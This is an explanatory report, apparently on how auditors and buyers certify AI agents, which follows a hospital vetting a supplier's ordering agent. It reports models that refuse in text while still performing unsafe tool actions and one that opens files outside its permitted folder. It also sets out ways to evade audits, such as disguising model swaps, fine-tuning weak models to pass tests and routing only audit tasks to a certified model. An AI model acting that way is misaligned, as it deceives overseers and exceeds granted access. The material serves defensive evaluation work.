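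Random variation makes the rule harder to use. An unchanged model that passes 95% of individual comparisons has only about an 8% chance of passing 50 in a row. The auditor therefore has to allow some failures, which makes a replacement model harder to detect.

### Identifying the model behind a coding agent

In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent works rather than what it writes. They tested coding agents, which edit and run software, on three small tasks. In the first, the agent fixes a bug, and the researchers record whether it checks its work. In the second, the first test run fails for a temporary reason. In the third, a test contradicts the instructions. Each task has an ordinary version and a changed one, so a full test takes six runs. Their system converts the runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent runs tests after its last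 edit, and finds the closest match in a library of known models.

The study covered 24 models from eight families, and three harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. For each combination of model and harness, the team collected 15 full tests as references and another 15 for the system to identify. When the reference library included every model, the system identified the right one in 91% to 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that models work in recognisable ways, even when their answers vary.

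An auditor's library may not include every possible replacement model. In a harder test, the library contained 16 models, and the system also had to recognise when a model was one of four not in the library. It correctly accepted 71% to 76% of tests from models in the library and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of tests from unfamiliar models.

If swaps are rare, those error rates produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 agents, of which 50 secretly run unfamiliar models. If the system confirms 73% of the honest agents and rejects 87% of the others, the auditor gets about 300 alarms, of which only about 44 are real. The auditor could use the test to decide which agents to investigate, but shouldn't revoke a credential because of one failed test.

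The test also requires the auditor to run the harness on its own computer and connect it to the model service. The supplier could use the test to check its model provider, but the hospital usually couldn't, because it sees only the messages from the supplier's agent.

### Adaptive adversaries and ordinary updates

Wang and colleagues tested two simple disguises on six models: telling the model to hide its identity and rewriting its final response. Identification accuracy stayed at 100% with one harness and fell from 97% to 92% at worst with another. They did not test a provider that trains a cheap model to copy an expensive one's behaviour, or one that recognises the audit and sends only the audit tasks to the certified model.

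Earlier work on text-based tests suggests that imitation is a serious threat. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, fine-tuned weaker models to pass as stronger ones. They proved, in a simplified theoretical setting, that limited fine-tuning can't make a weak model match a strong one on everything. But the weak model only has to match on the kinds of question an auditor asks, and auditors can ask only a limited number. The attack consistently defeated representative tests while the weak model stayed useful for ordinary work. They assumed that the attacker knew the auditor's method and the kinds of question to expect, but not the exact questions, which is a fair assumption for a public certification scheme.

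A provider could also switch models partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model continuing another model's conversation can pick up the first model's recognisable style, which would make a late switch harder to detect.

Honest providers can trigger false alarms, because they change settings that affect a model's answers without replacing the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists random variation, penalties for repetition and default instructions among these settings. Its method relies on the fact that a new setting tends to shift all the answers a little, whereas sending some requests to a cheaper model produces a few very unusual answers. The paper reports that this method detects low rates of substitution with few queries, without raising false alarms about honest providers.

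Comparisons with a fixed reference also go out of date. If the supplier openly moves to a newer version of its model, the agent should fail a test designed to recognise the old one. The auditor then needs a new reference and must decide whether the old audit still counts.

### When should a change void the certification?

*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses when changes to an agent's weights, instructions and conversations make it a different agent, and compares the problem to the ship of Theseus. An auditor only has to decide whether its evidence still supports the claim it signed, and it can do that without answering this question.

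Voiding the certification whenever a certified hash changes would be simple, but even correcting a spelling mistake would void it. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. These would take almost no computing time, but weekly audits at $10,000 each would cost $520,000 a year. A supplier might put off security updates to avoid paying for new audits.

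*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that each certification include a list, readable by software, of the changes that void it. Its list includes:

- new kinds of use, or actions with more serious consequences;
- new access, or new ways of delegating work to other agents;
- removal of an important control;
- a change to the model or harness that could alter the behaviour tested.

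The last item requires judgment, because nobody can tell in advance which changes will alter behaviour. Kang and Hsu's results suggest that an auditor should assume any model swap might do so and test the agent's actions before deciding. The auditor could start by repeating the parts of the audit most relevant to the claim, which for the supplier would be those on payment details.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also gain new powers without any new code if the company behind one of its tools changes what that tool offers. The paper lists corrupted memory as another reason for revocation. Zhou's hash leaves out memory because memory changes with every conversation, so an auditor relying on the hash would need another way to detect the corruption.

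When a certified agent changes, a system can reduce its permissions without revoking them all. In *Anumati* (2026), a changed hash of the agent's model, tools or settings triggers a fresh evaluation of its permissions. Under *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent keeps only the authority that the remaining evidence supports. In the paper's hypothetical example, a trading agent that moves to a model with a weaker testing record may still analyse investments and make recommendations, but it may not place orders. The hospital could similarly let the supplier's agent quote prices after a model swap but withhold payment details until the auditor had repeated its tests.

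All of this depends on someone reporting the change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that model developers announce significant changes, including fine-tuning and new capabilities, and that companies deploying agents have those agents attested again. A supplier has less to lose by reporting a swap if its agent can keep quoting prices during the retest.

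## What goes wrong when a certification is accepted for a use it never covered?

The hospital can still be wrong to rely on the credential for something the auditor never examined, even if nobody has hacked the auditor, the audit was thorough, the credential is current, and the supplier's agent is exactly the one the auditor tested. The audit covered order processing. If the hospital gives the agent access to patient records so that it can forecast demand, the checks on the signature, trust list, expiry date, revocation status and proof of key control will all still pass, because none of them depends on what the hospital uses the agent for.

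A certification's scope is the set of tasks, conditions, versions and dates it covers. A verifier can exceed that scope in four ways.

| Mistake | What the issuer established | What the hospital wrongly infers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task | The agent processes orders without leaking payment details | It will keep patient records safe |
| Wrong conditions or users | It did so while an employee approved each order | It will do so unattended |
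| Wrong object | The supplier's company has sound security procedures | The supplier's agent behaves safely |
| Wrong meaning | The agent is "verified", meaning that a registered company runs it | The agent is "verified", meaning that somebody tested it |

A change in conditions is easy to miss because the task keeps the same name. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites aviation, where US regulators require sensors to be tested in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. For an ordering agent, the equivalent conditions might be a broken tool, a hostile customer or a message in another language.

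### An average that hides a weak score

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, propose an identity system in which an issuer runs standard tests on an agent and signs the scores. Their sample credential uses AgentBench, a collection of tests for agents. It contains scores of 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using a web shop, 0.68 for working with an operating system and 0.89 for lateral thinking. The overall score is the average:

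(0.82 + 0.75 + 0.68 + 0.89) / 4 = 0.785

These figures are hypothetical. Suppose the hospital wants an agent to maintain its servers, and its software accepts any agent with an overall score of at least 0.75. It would accept this one, even though the credential lists a score of only 0.68 for the relevant kind of work, because the hospital's rule doesn't use that score.

An average can hide a very low score in one area. An agent with three perfect scores and a zero for operating-system work would average exactly 0.75 and pass. To be sure that none of the four scores was below 0.75, the hospital would have to require an average of at least 0.9375, which would exclude many suitable agents. It would do better to require 0.75 on the operating-system tests and ignore the other three scores.

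In AgentDID, the verifier checks the issuer, the signatures, the subject, the expiry date and a fresh nonce, but not whether the claim fits the task. Xu and colleagues mention attackers who use valid credentials out of their intended context, but their security proof covers only forged presentations, forged credentials and altered keys. It doesn't rule out a genuine credential being presented for the wrong task.

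The system also lets the verifier set a small trial task that uses the tools the verifier needs. In the paper's example, the agent summarises a text, looks up the date and calculates a hash. Completing this task would show that the agent and its tools work, but it would show very little about how well the agent maintains a server.

### A second company called Stripe

In 2017, security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payments company of that name is incorporated in Delaware. The certificate authority Comodo then issued Carroll's company an Extended Validation certificate, a stricter type. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes Carroll's estimate that the process took less than an hour of work and cost about $177.

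Apple's Safari browser made the confusion worse. It hid the web address of such a site and displayed "Stripe, Inc" instead (Willison, 2017, *12th December 2017*). A visitor might reasonably have taken this to mean the payments company, but Comodo had confirmed only that a company with that name existed.

Carroll's certificate was genuine. When another certificate authority also issued one to the Kentucky company, Hardeman (2018) objected on Mozilla's mailing list. Ryan Sleevi replied that that certificate "fully complies with all stated expectations" of the rules for these certificates.

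Comodo revoked the certificate it had issued in March 2018, then decided that this had been a mistake. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) explains that an employee had considered the certificate misleading, partly because Carroll had chosen the name for its potential to confuse. Managers concluded that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone with it. They apologised and offered a replacement.

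DigiCert (2018) described a partial defence. Its software compares each new request with the company names in earlier certificates and holds back any that match, so that staff can contact the existing holder. But honest companies can share a name, and DigiCert admitted that its process for resolving conflicts was not well defined. The hospital can avoid the problem by matching a supplier's registration number and place of registration instead of its name. Even then, it would know which company it was dealing with but would still have to find out whether that company's agent was secure.

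### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone covered by its CE mark, which allows a product onto the European market. According to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, PIP sold nearly a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times from 1997 to 2010 and never reported a breach of the rules.

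National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* describes TÜV's work as auditing PIP's quality system, examining the product's design and carrying out surveillance. A patient could easily have taken the CE mark to mean that somebody had also tested the gel. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that EU law did not generally oblige such a certifier to examine devices, read business records or make unannounced visits, but did require it to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

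PIP also deceived its inspectors by hiding the gel it really used. The Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence said that PIP's gel purchases did not match the number of implants it made, and that this called for further investigation. Unannounced checks would have exposed the fraud. France's highest court later confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. However, the Cour de cassation (2023) faulted an appeal court for blaming the certifier for the whole period from April 2001. The fraud had begun only in late 2002, and the appeal court itself had found that an audit in November 2004 should have caught the discrepancy.

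PIP was therefore partly a case of fraud and poor auditing. But even a more careful audit of the quality system would have examined the company's procedures and records rather than tested the gel in each implant.

Buyers of AI agents could make the same mistake. Accredited firms certify organisations' compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that such a certificate doesn't cover how any particular agent behaves. The SOC 2 reports that Delve's clients bought likewise concern a company's controls. Either document might give the hospital some reason to expect careful work from a supplier, but it wouldn't show that the supplier's agent protects payment details.

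### Does safety in one field predict safety in another?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the hospital shouldn't assume an agent that is safe with orders will also be safe with patient records. Ignoring the certification's scope could therefore do harm.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models in six fields, with about 126 runs for each combination of model and field. It measured how often the models' tool calls were safe. The table shows results for three of the models and the average for all six.

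| Share of runs with safe actions | HR | Legal | Pharma | Finance | Education | DevOps (running software systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 98% | 94% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 44% | 16% | 26% | 12% | 38% |
| Kimi | 57% | 54% | 28% | 21% | 13% | 7% |
| Average of six models | 56% | 54% | 33% | 33% | 20% | 21% |

A certificate based on Claude's 98% in HR would be very misleading about its work in DevOps, where about half its runs were unsafe. Rankings carried over between fields better than scores did. Claude came first in every field, though Kimi came second in HR and second from last in DevOps. The paper says no model reversed the order of difficulty, but its figures contradict this. DevOps was Claude's worst field, but GPT-5.2 did better there than in three others.

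The same study found that models sometimes refused a request in their written response but carried it out anyway. This happened 219 times under instructions that stressed safety, including 108 times in the legal field. A test of an agent's written responses therefore doesn't cover its actions.

An agent's competence varies between fields too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on five kinds of business work. Across 14 models, the average success rate was 59% in retail and 33% in car insurance. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of retail attempts but only 8% of car insurance attempts. Different models led in different fields, although three models exceeded 50% in all five.

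*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) provides a real counterpart to the AgentDID example. On its 555 business tasks, GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B both scored 64.32% overall. GPT-4.1 Nano scored 81% in retail but 32% in customer support, while Nemotron's results were more even. A hospital choosing a help-desk agent could not see this difference in the overall scores.

Tests described as safety tests can also rank the same models differently. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran three such tests on 18 models from 2024 and 2025. One measures whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, another whether it resists planted instructions, and the third how much of a harmful task it completes. The median correlation between the rankings was only 0.22, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship.

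Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on the harmful tasks, 0.89 out of 1, but one of the worst for resisting planted instructions, 0.32. Its high score on the harmful tasks may partly reflect incompetence, because a model that tries to do a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. If a supplier replaced such a model with a more capable one, the new model might complete harmful tasks that the old one failed.

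Wang and colleagues stress that the tests measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being invalid, but one can't replace another. They ran each test only once per model, and they show that results from small samples can be unstable. An apparent trade-off between two of the tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they included all 18.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found even less agreement when it compared how four safety tests ranked 12 models. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four unrelated rankings would score about 0.25 on average, so the result gives no evidence that the tests rank models in a similar order.

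Even within a single test, agents can score similarly on most aspects of safety and very differently on one. *AcademiClaw* (2026) scored six models on five aspects of safety. The models were within about ten points of each other on four of them, but 53 points separated the highest and lowest scores for keeping to the assigned workspace. Two Claude models scored 83 to 85 and Gemini scored 32, mostly because Gemini opened files outside the permitted folder. Safety scores were also only weakly related to task performance, so a certificate of competence would be weak evidence of safety.

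Some behaviour does carry over from one setting to another. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) used 55 file tasks to set up a defence against multi-step attacks, then tested it unchanged in eight other settings, including databases and online shopping. Attacks succeeded at most 13.3% of the time in any new setting, and never with one of the three model families. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that five of six models kept the same order, from cautious to bold, across three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in one task and the most cautious in the other two. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the harmful-task test and a test of whether models resist being tricked into giving harmful answers.

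Safety seems to carry over best when both settings call for the same behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. The hospital can't assume that an agent that refuses to help a criminal will also notice instructions planted in an invoice. None of these studies examined certified agents in real use, where the job could differ more from the test.

### Putting the scope into the credential

The issuer can record the scope in fields with agreed codes, so that the hospital's software can compare them with its request. The supplier's credential might have separate fields for the task, the thing examined (a company, a model or a configured agent), the conditions, the exclusions and the definition of each label. If the credential listed a company as the thing examined, software looking for evidence about an agent would refuse it. The software should also treat an empty field as "not tested", because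 otherwise the vaguest credential would be accepted for the most uses.

Website certificates have had a simple version of this for years. A purpose field lists what the holder may use the certificate for, such as proving the identity of a website or of the software connecting to it. Software can refuse a certificate if the field doesn't list the intended use.

A case from August 2025 shows the benefits and limits of such fields. r.delval (2025), in *Certigna*, reported to Mozilla's tracker that the French certificate authority Certigna had issued 3,438 certificates since 2015 that were valid only for identifying connecting software. French rules required it to keep that purpose separate from identifying websites, but browser makers' rules did not allow an authority that issued website certificates to also issue these. Certigna stopped issuing them within minutes of learning of the conflict,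 and the 692 that were still valid were all out of use within a week.

The purpose field had worked, since nobody could have used these certificates to impersonate a website, but two sets of rules conflicted over who could issue them. Credentials for agents that work in both hospitals and banks could run into similar conflicts.

Certigna's certificates also contained more detailed policy codes, which a reviewer said did not match the issuing authority's codes. Under a strict reading of the standard, software should have rejected the certificates. Certigna replied that nobody had reported a problem in over 20 years, and concluded that software rarely if ever enforces the codes. A scope field likewise doesn't restrict how a credential is used if verifiers ignore it. In a related failure, Microsoft's mail system accepted a key for consumer accounts as valid for government ones.

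A purpose field with a few fixed values can't capture much of what matters about an agent. A code for "order processing", for example, wouldn't show whether an employee reads each order before approving it.

### Reliability profiles for finance

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes a much more detailed description. It defines the scope of a claim about an agent as:

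S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is how independently the agent works, on a five-level scale. O is the setting, including the use, customers, data and jurisdiction. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action the agent may and may not take, chosen from a list of 12 that runs from reading data to creating other agents. C is the set of controls around the agent. The profile also lists the claim's exclusions, its expiry date and the changes that void it.

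In one of the draft's examples, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes to internal services. It may not merge or deploy those changes, and a person must approve every merge. The claim lasts a month and does not cover systems that customers use, so a bank that wanted the agent to work on its public website would need a separate assessment.

The draft uses minimum scores, or "floors", instead of averages. An agent that scores below one floor can't get a profile, however well it does on everything else. Under a floor of 0.75 for operating-system work, the agent in the AgentDID credential would have failed.

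The profile also covers conditions that are stated but not met in practice. Suppose a bank says that staff approve each of an agent's important actions. If the approval log shows that they approve everything reflexively, the agent moves to a more independent level, because nobody is really checking its work. The verifier otherwise could not see this.

These ideas have had little testing. One of the first questions for the pilots set out in the draft is whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. If they wouldn't, identical codes could have different meanings. At the two lower levels of assurance, the institution also vouches for its own agent.

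### Separate credentials for separate contexts

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes replacing a single reputation score with a portfolio of credentials, each for a particular context. One reason is that an agent can raise a general score by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. Under the proposal, a company that needed a legal document translated would look for an agent with a credential for legal translation.

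They don't think credentials are enough where mistakes are serious. An agent could have standing permission for routine, reversible tasks based on a safety certificate or a good reputation. But in healthcare, it would get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The paper does not test this, but the hospital could easily adopt the distinction because it already knows which tasks involve patient data.

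Ten tasks, three groups of users and two levels of supervision make 60 contexts, and auditing all of them at $10,000 each would cost $600,000. Auditors can reduce this cost by testing the common parts once. If $8,000 of each audit went on checks that apply everywhere and $2,000 on checks specific to the context, auditing five contexts would cost $18,000 instead of $50,000.

Small tests can also be informative for comparing agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) drew random samples from nine existing sets of agent tests. Model rankings based on only 15 tasks from each set had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full rankings, at an estimated saving of 82%. But a high ranking doesn't guarantee quality. If an agent passes 12 of 15 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%, so a hospital that needed at least 75% would have to test it further.

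### When is a broad certificate good enough?

Broad certificates have advantages. One audit can serve hundreds of customers, a small supplier can afford it, and buyers can compare agents that have all taken the same test. If every hospital demanded its own audit, perhaps only large suppliers could sell to hospitals.

Certifications work best for facts that don't depend on the task, such as which company runs an agent. They can also work for a control that the same software enforces everywhere. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a shared profile for platforms on which a bank's staff build their own agents. The profile might certify that no agent on the platform can move money, because the platform blocks any attempt to do so. It would cover only these limits, not the quality of any agent's work. A fault in the platform would also void the profile of every agent built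 on it.

The draft includes an optional test in which an independent assessor runs agents from different institutions in the same artificial environment. Using one environment for everyone makes the results comparable, but it also means that the test environment differs from each institution's real one.

For other claims, the hospital can compare the cost of a separate test with the expected harm it would prevent. If a test would reliably reveal the problem, it is worth buying when:

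C < q × L

Here C is the cost of the test, q is the chance that the broad certificate is misleading for this use, and L is the loss if it is. If the test costs $2,000 and the chance of being misled is 10%, the test is worth buying when the loss would exceed $20,000. The loss from a returnable order of gloves probably wouldn't exceed that, but the loss from a leak of patient records could be many times higher. q is hard to estimate, but the studies above suggest that it can be high when the new task differs from the certified one.

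### Who should check the fit?

The hospital, as verifier, has to make the final decision, because only it knows what it is about to let the agent do. An auditor that signed a credential in June can't foresee that a purchasing department will use it in November to justify sharing patient data. Policing a credential's use afterwards is also awkward for the issuer. Comodo revoked a certificate that met the rules because an employee thought it might mislead people, and then had to apologise.

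But the hospital can check the fit only if the issuer has made the scope clear. The auditor should state what it examined, under which conditions and what it left out in the signed credential, because a separate report may go unread. The supplier shouldn't present the credential as evidence for anything outside that scope, and its contract with the hospital could make it liable for doing so.

The PIP litigation suggests how responsibility for harm might be divided. The Court of Justice held that certification was meant to protect patients, but it did not require the certifier to examine every device, and it left national law to decide when a careless certifier must compensate patients. By analogy, an auditor would be responsible for careless work within the audit's scope, and the hospital for relying on the audit outside that scope. The hospital's patients, like the women with PIP implants,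 would have had no say in the audit or in how it was used.

Someone at the hospital has to turn this into rules before the first offer arrives. For each kind of request, the rules should name the claim, the conditions and the minimum result that the hospital requires. Ordinary code can then compare these requirements with the credential. If a language model interpreted the scope instead, a supplier's agent might manipulate it into treating "order processing" as including access to patient records. When the code can't find a match, a staff member with the authority to refuse should decide.

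## How do these failures combine, and when does fixing one make another worse?

One attack can exploit several weaknesses at once. Suppose an intruder gets into the auditor's issuing system on day 0 and issues a credential to the agent of a glove supplier that doesn't exist. The auditor notices on day 10 and revokes the credential on day 13. The hospital's software stores status answers for a day, so it may accept the credential until day 14. Meanwhile the hospital pays the fake supplier $1,000 a day for gloves due in three weeks, so no missed delivery reveals the fraud. These figures and those in the table are invented. The table shows how much each defence would help.

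| Change | Hospital stops accepting the credential | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 14 | $14,000 |
| The agent must prove control of its key | Day 14 | $14,000 |
| The hospital fetches a new status list every five minutes | Day 13 | $13,000 |
| The auditor revokes one day after noticing | Day 12 | $12,000 |
| Credentials last only an hour | Day 10 | $10,000 |
| The auditor compares new credentials with its audit records daily, and notices on day 1 | Day 5 | $5,000 |
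| Daily comparison, revocation after one day and five-minute status lists together | Day 2 | $2,000 |
| The hospital never has more than $3,000 prepaid with one supplier | Day 14 | $3,000 |

Faster publication helps little because the stored status answer accounts for only one of the 14 days, while detection accounts for ten. If the auditor noticed on day 1, the same five-minute list would remove one day out of five. Parakhin warns that treating revocation as instantaneous underestimates the damage because it leaves out the time between sending a notice and confirming its arrival. That delay matters most when detection is already quick.

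Proof of key control doesn't help, because the intruder put his own public key in the credential. Hour-long credentials help because the auditor can shut the intruder out on day 10, before working out what to revoke. But if he had copied the signing key, he could keep signing new ones until the hospital stopped accepting that key.

Suppose the hospital also misapplies the credential and gives the fake supplier access to patient records on day 0. The intruder could copy the records in minutes, so even the two-day response would come too late. A rule against granting access to patient records based on an order-processing audit would have prevented this loss, but not the loss from the prepaid gloves.

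### Short lifetimes need an issuer that is always online

Website certificate lifetimes are getting shorter, though they are still far longer than an hour. Let's Encrypt will cut its default lifetime from 90 to 64 days on 10 February 2027, according to Markovic's *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026). Let’s Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives a maximum of 45 days by February 2028 and describes an optional six-day certificate.

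Shorter credential lifetimes leave less time to fix a fault at the issuer. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates because some new intermediate certificates lacked the field that lists their permitted uses. Intermediate certificates link a website's certificate to the issuer's main key. Let's Encrypt resolved the problem in about two and a half hours, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting.

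Suppose agents renew their credentials when a third of the lifetime remains, and issuance halts for about two and a half hours. Agents with 90-day certificates have 30 days left to renew, and those with one-day credentials have eight hours, so the halt affects neither group. Agents with one-hour credentials have only 20 minutes, and none of them would hold a valid credential for the last hour and a half of the halt. An auditor should therefore choose a lifetime that leaves agents more time to renew than its longest likely outage.

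The auditor can limit the risk of keeping a signing key online by using two keys. An offline key signs audit results, and an online key signs only short statements that an existing audit is still valid. If the hospital requires both signatures, an intruder who controls the online server can keep confirming a bad credential but can't certify an invented supplier.

Some systems check tokens locally to avoid the traffic and delay of contacting the issuer for every request, and accept short token lifetimes in return. *FirecREST v2* (2025) describes one that gives software access to supercomputers and uses very short-lived tokens.

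Fast revocation can also make an issuer breach worse. An intruder who can revoke credentials could revoke every honest supplier's, and a hospital that updates its revocation list every five minutes would stop buying from all of them within minutes. The auditor could require a second employee to approve mass revocations, but this would slow its response to a real emergency.

### Status queries and privacy

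Live status queries let the issuer see who is dealing with whom, which was Let's Encrypt's main reason for ending them. In a threat model published in June 2026, the W3C examined this problem for people's credentials, especially those issued by governments, but much of the analysis applies to companies too. The model treats every party as a possible threat to the others. For example, an issuer might track holders, alone or with a verifier. It aims for credentials that are verifiable, minimal (revealing no more than necessary) and unlinkable (so that nobody can connect one use with another). Revocation puts these aims in conflict, because checking whether a credential is still valid can make its uses linkable.

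The W3C calls contacting the issuer "phoning home" and notes that looking up a holder's identifier on a server the issuer controls can reveal the same information. A wallet may also phone home by sending usage statistics to its maker. The threat model recommends telling holders when a credential phones home and asking for their consent.

It also lists designs that avoid the query. The table applies them to the hospital.

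| Design | How the hospital checks | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Live query | It asks about one credential | Which supplier the hospital is checking, and when |
| Status list | It downloads the whole list and reads one entry | That the hospital downloaded the list |
| Status assertion | The supplier's agent presents a recent signed statement that its credential is valid | That the supplier's agent fetched a statement |
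| Cryptographic accumulator | The supplier's agent proves that its credential belongs to the current valid set | That somebody fetched the current value |

An accumulator is a short value calculated from the whole set of valid credentials. Each holder also has a value called a witness, which it uses to prove that its credential is in the set without revealing which one it is. When the issuer revokes a credential, it publishes a new accumulator value. Holders of valid credentials can update their witnesses to match, but the revoked holder can't.

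These designs can give older answers than a live query. *Synchronic Web Digital Identity* (2025) describes all revocation systems as a compromise between integrity and confidentiality, with near-instant live queries at one end.

The private designs can also make a stolen key harder to detect. If a thief signs a credential on his own computer, its serial number will probably not appear in the auditor's records, so a live query about it would warn the auditor the first time the hospital checked. In the example, the auditor could detect the stolen key on day 0 instead of day 10. With a status list, the auditor gets no warning, and the thief can copy the list position of a credential that is still valid.

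The hospital could send its queries through an independent relay that hides who is asking. The auditor would still see the unknown serial number but not which hospital had received it. The hospital must also take the status server's address from its trust list, because a thief with the signing key can write any address into a forged credential.

Blackburn and colleagues propose reducing the number of checks by rechecking a credential at particular events, such as the start of a payment, a change in a company's ownership or an update to a sanctions list. Fewer queries reveal less to the issuer, but the hospital would need a reliable way to learn of events such as a change of ownership.

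### Shared chips and narrow credentials

Hardware can protect an agent's key and report which software is running. This makes it harder to copy the key or swap the model, but it also makes many credentials depend on a few chip makers. Suppose the hospital requires signatures from two independent auditors, and both use the same chip's reports to confirm which agent is running. An attacker who can forge those reports can deceive both auditors. If the hospital then refuses all reports from that kind of chip, it also turns away honest suppliers that use it. The W3C raises a related concern that people could lose access to public services if digital identity depends on hardware they don't have.

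Narrow scopes prevent misapplied certifications, but they require more credentials and often more issuers. Suppose an order requires five narrow credentials from five auditors, and each auditor's status service is down 0.1% of the time. If the outages are independent, the hospital can't complete its checks about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, compared with nine hours for a single auditor. Staff who see many honest orders fail may start to approve exceptions without looking at them.

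How this affects security depends on how the hospital uses the credentials. An attacker who needs all five has to deceive five auditors. But if each credential alone gives access to something valuable, the attacker can choose which auditor to attack, as with a long trust list.

### Reviews on a public registry

The hospital could also look for evidence that doesn't come from an auditor. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six bases for trust between agents: third-party credentials, an agent's own claims, cryptographic proof, deposits, reputation and limits on what an agent can do. It concludes that no single one is enough. The paper compares designs without testing them experimentally, but there is now good data on how reputation works in an open market.

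ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of agents on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. An identity registry lists each agent, a reputation registry stores feedback, and a validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operators can review it.

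In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May, a total of 173,473 registrations and 155,300 feedback records. They found no validation registry in operation there, so they could not measure how well independent checks would work.

| Finding | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
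|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
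| Median cost of moving a score across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry's own summary is an average, and the standard sets almost no limit on the numbers reviewers can enter. If an agent has *n* reviews averaging *m*, a single review can move the average to any target *t* with the value:

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. One review of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

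Keeping review scores between 0 and 100 would stop this trick, but an attacker could still submit several top scores. An agent with four reviews averaging 80 would need four more reviews of 100 to raise its average to 90, though one review was enough for the median agent in the study.

The scores often don't measure the same thing. Reviewers used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, response times and revenue in dollars.

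Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source. A shared source is a reasonable sign of coordination but not proof of fraud, since a company might honestly set up accounts for many users. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about nine on BNB Smart Chain.

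The market was also very small. The researchers could attribute $0.70 in payments to the median agent on Base, and they did not measure whether anyone lost money because of a false score. The market has grown since then. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agents by October.

For now, a good score on such a registry adds almost nothing to a credential. The intruder in the example could post a hundred excellent reviews on Base for about 27 cents. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) similarly concludes that these registries show that a record exists but not that it means anything.

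Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a payment or task, using medians, and limiting the influence of reviewers who share a source of money. Proof of payment alone wouldn't be enough, because a fraudster can pay one of his own accounts from another and keep the money. Delivery records from the hospital itself and from other hospitals it knows are much better evidence. But these records build up slowly, which puts new suppliers at a disadvantage.

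Separate records for separate tasks build up even more slowly. Software can fill the gaps with evidence from related tasks, but *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) warns that an attacker can exploit this to carry a good reputation from one skill to another. For example, a supplier's agent might earn its record on simple price quotes and then use it to get access to payment details.

### Deposits and insurance

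An agent with an honest track record may still cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that earns fees on the business it handles but can steal some of the money and restart under a new identity. A better reputation brings more business, which increases both its future fees and the amount it can steal.

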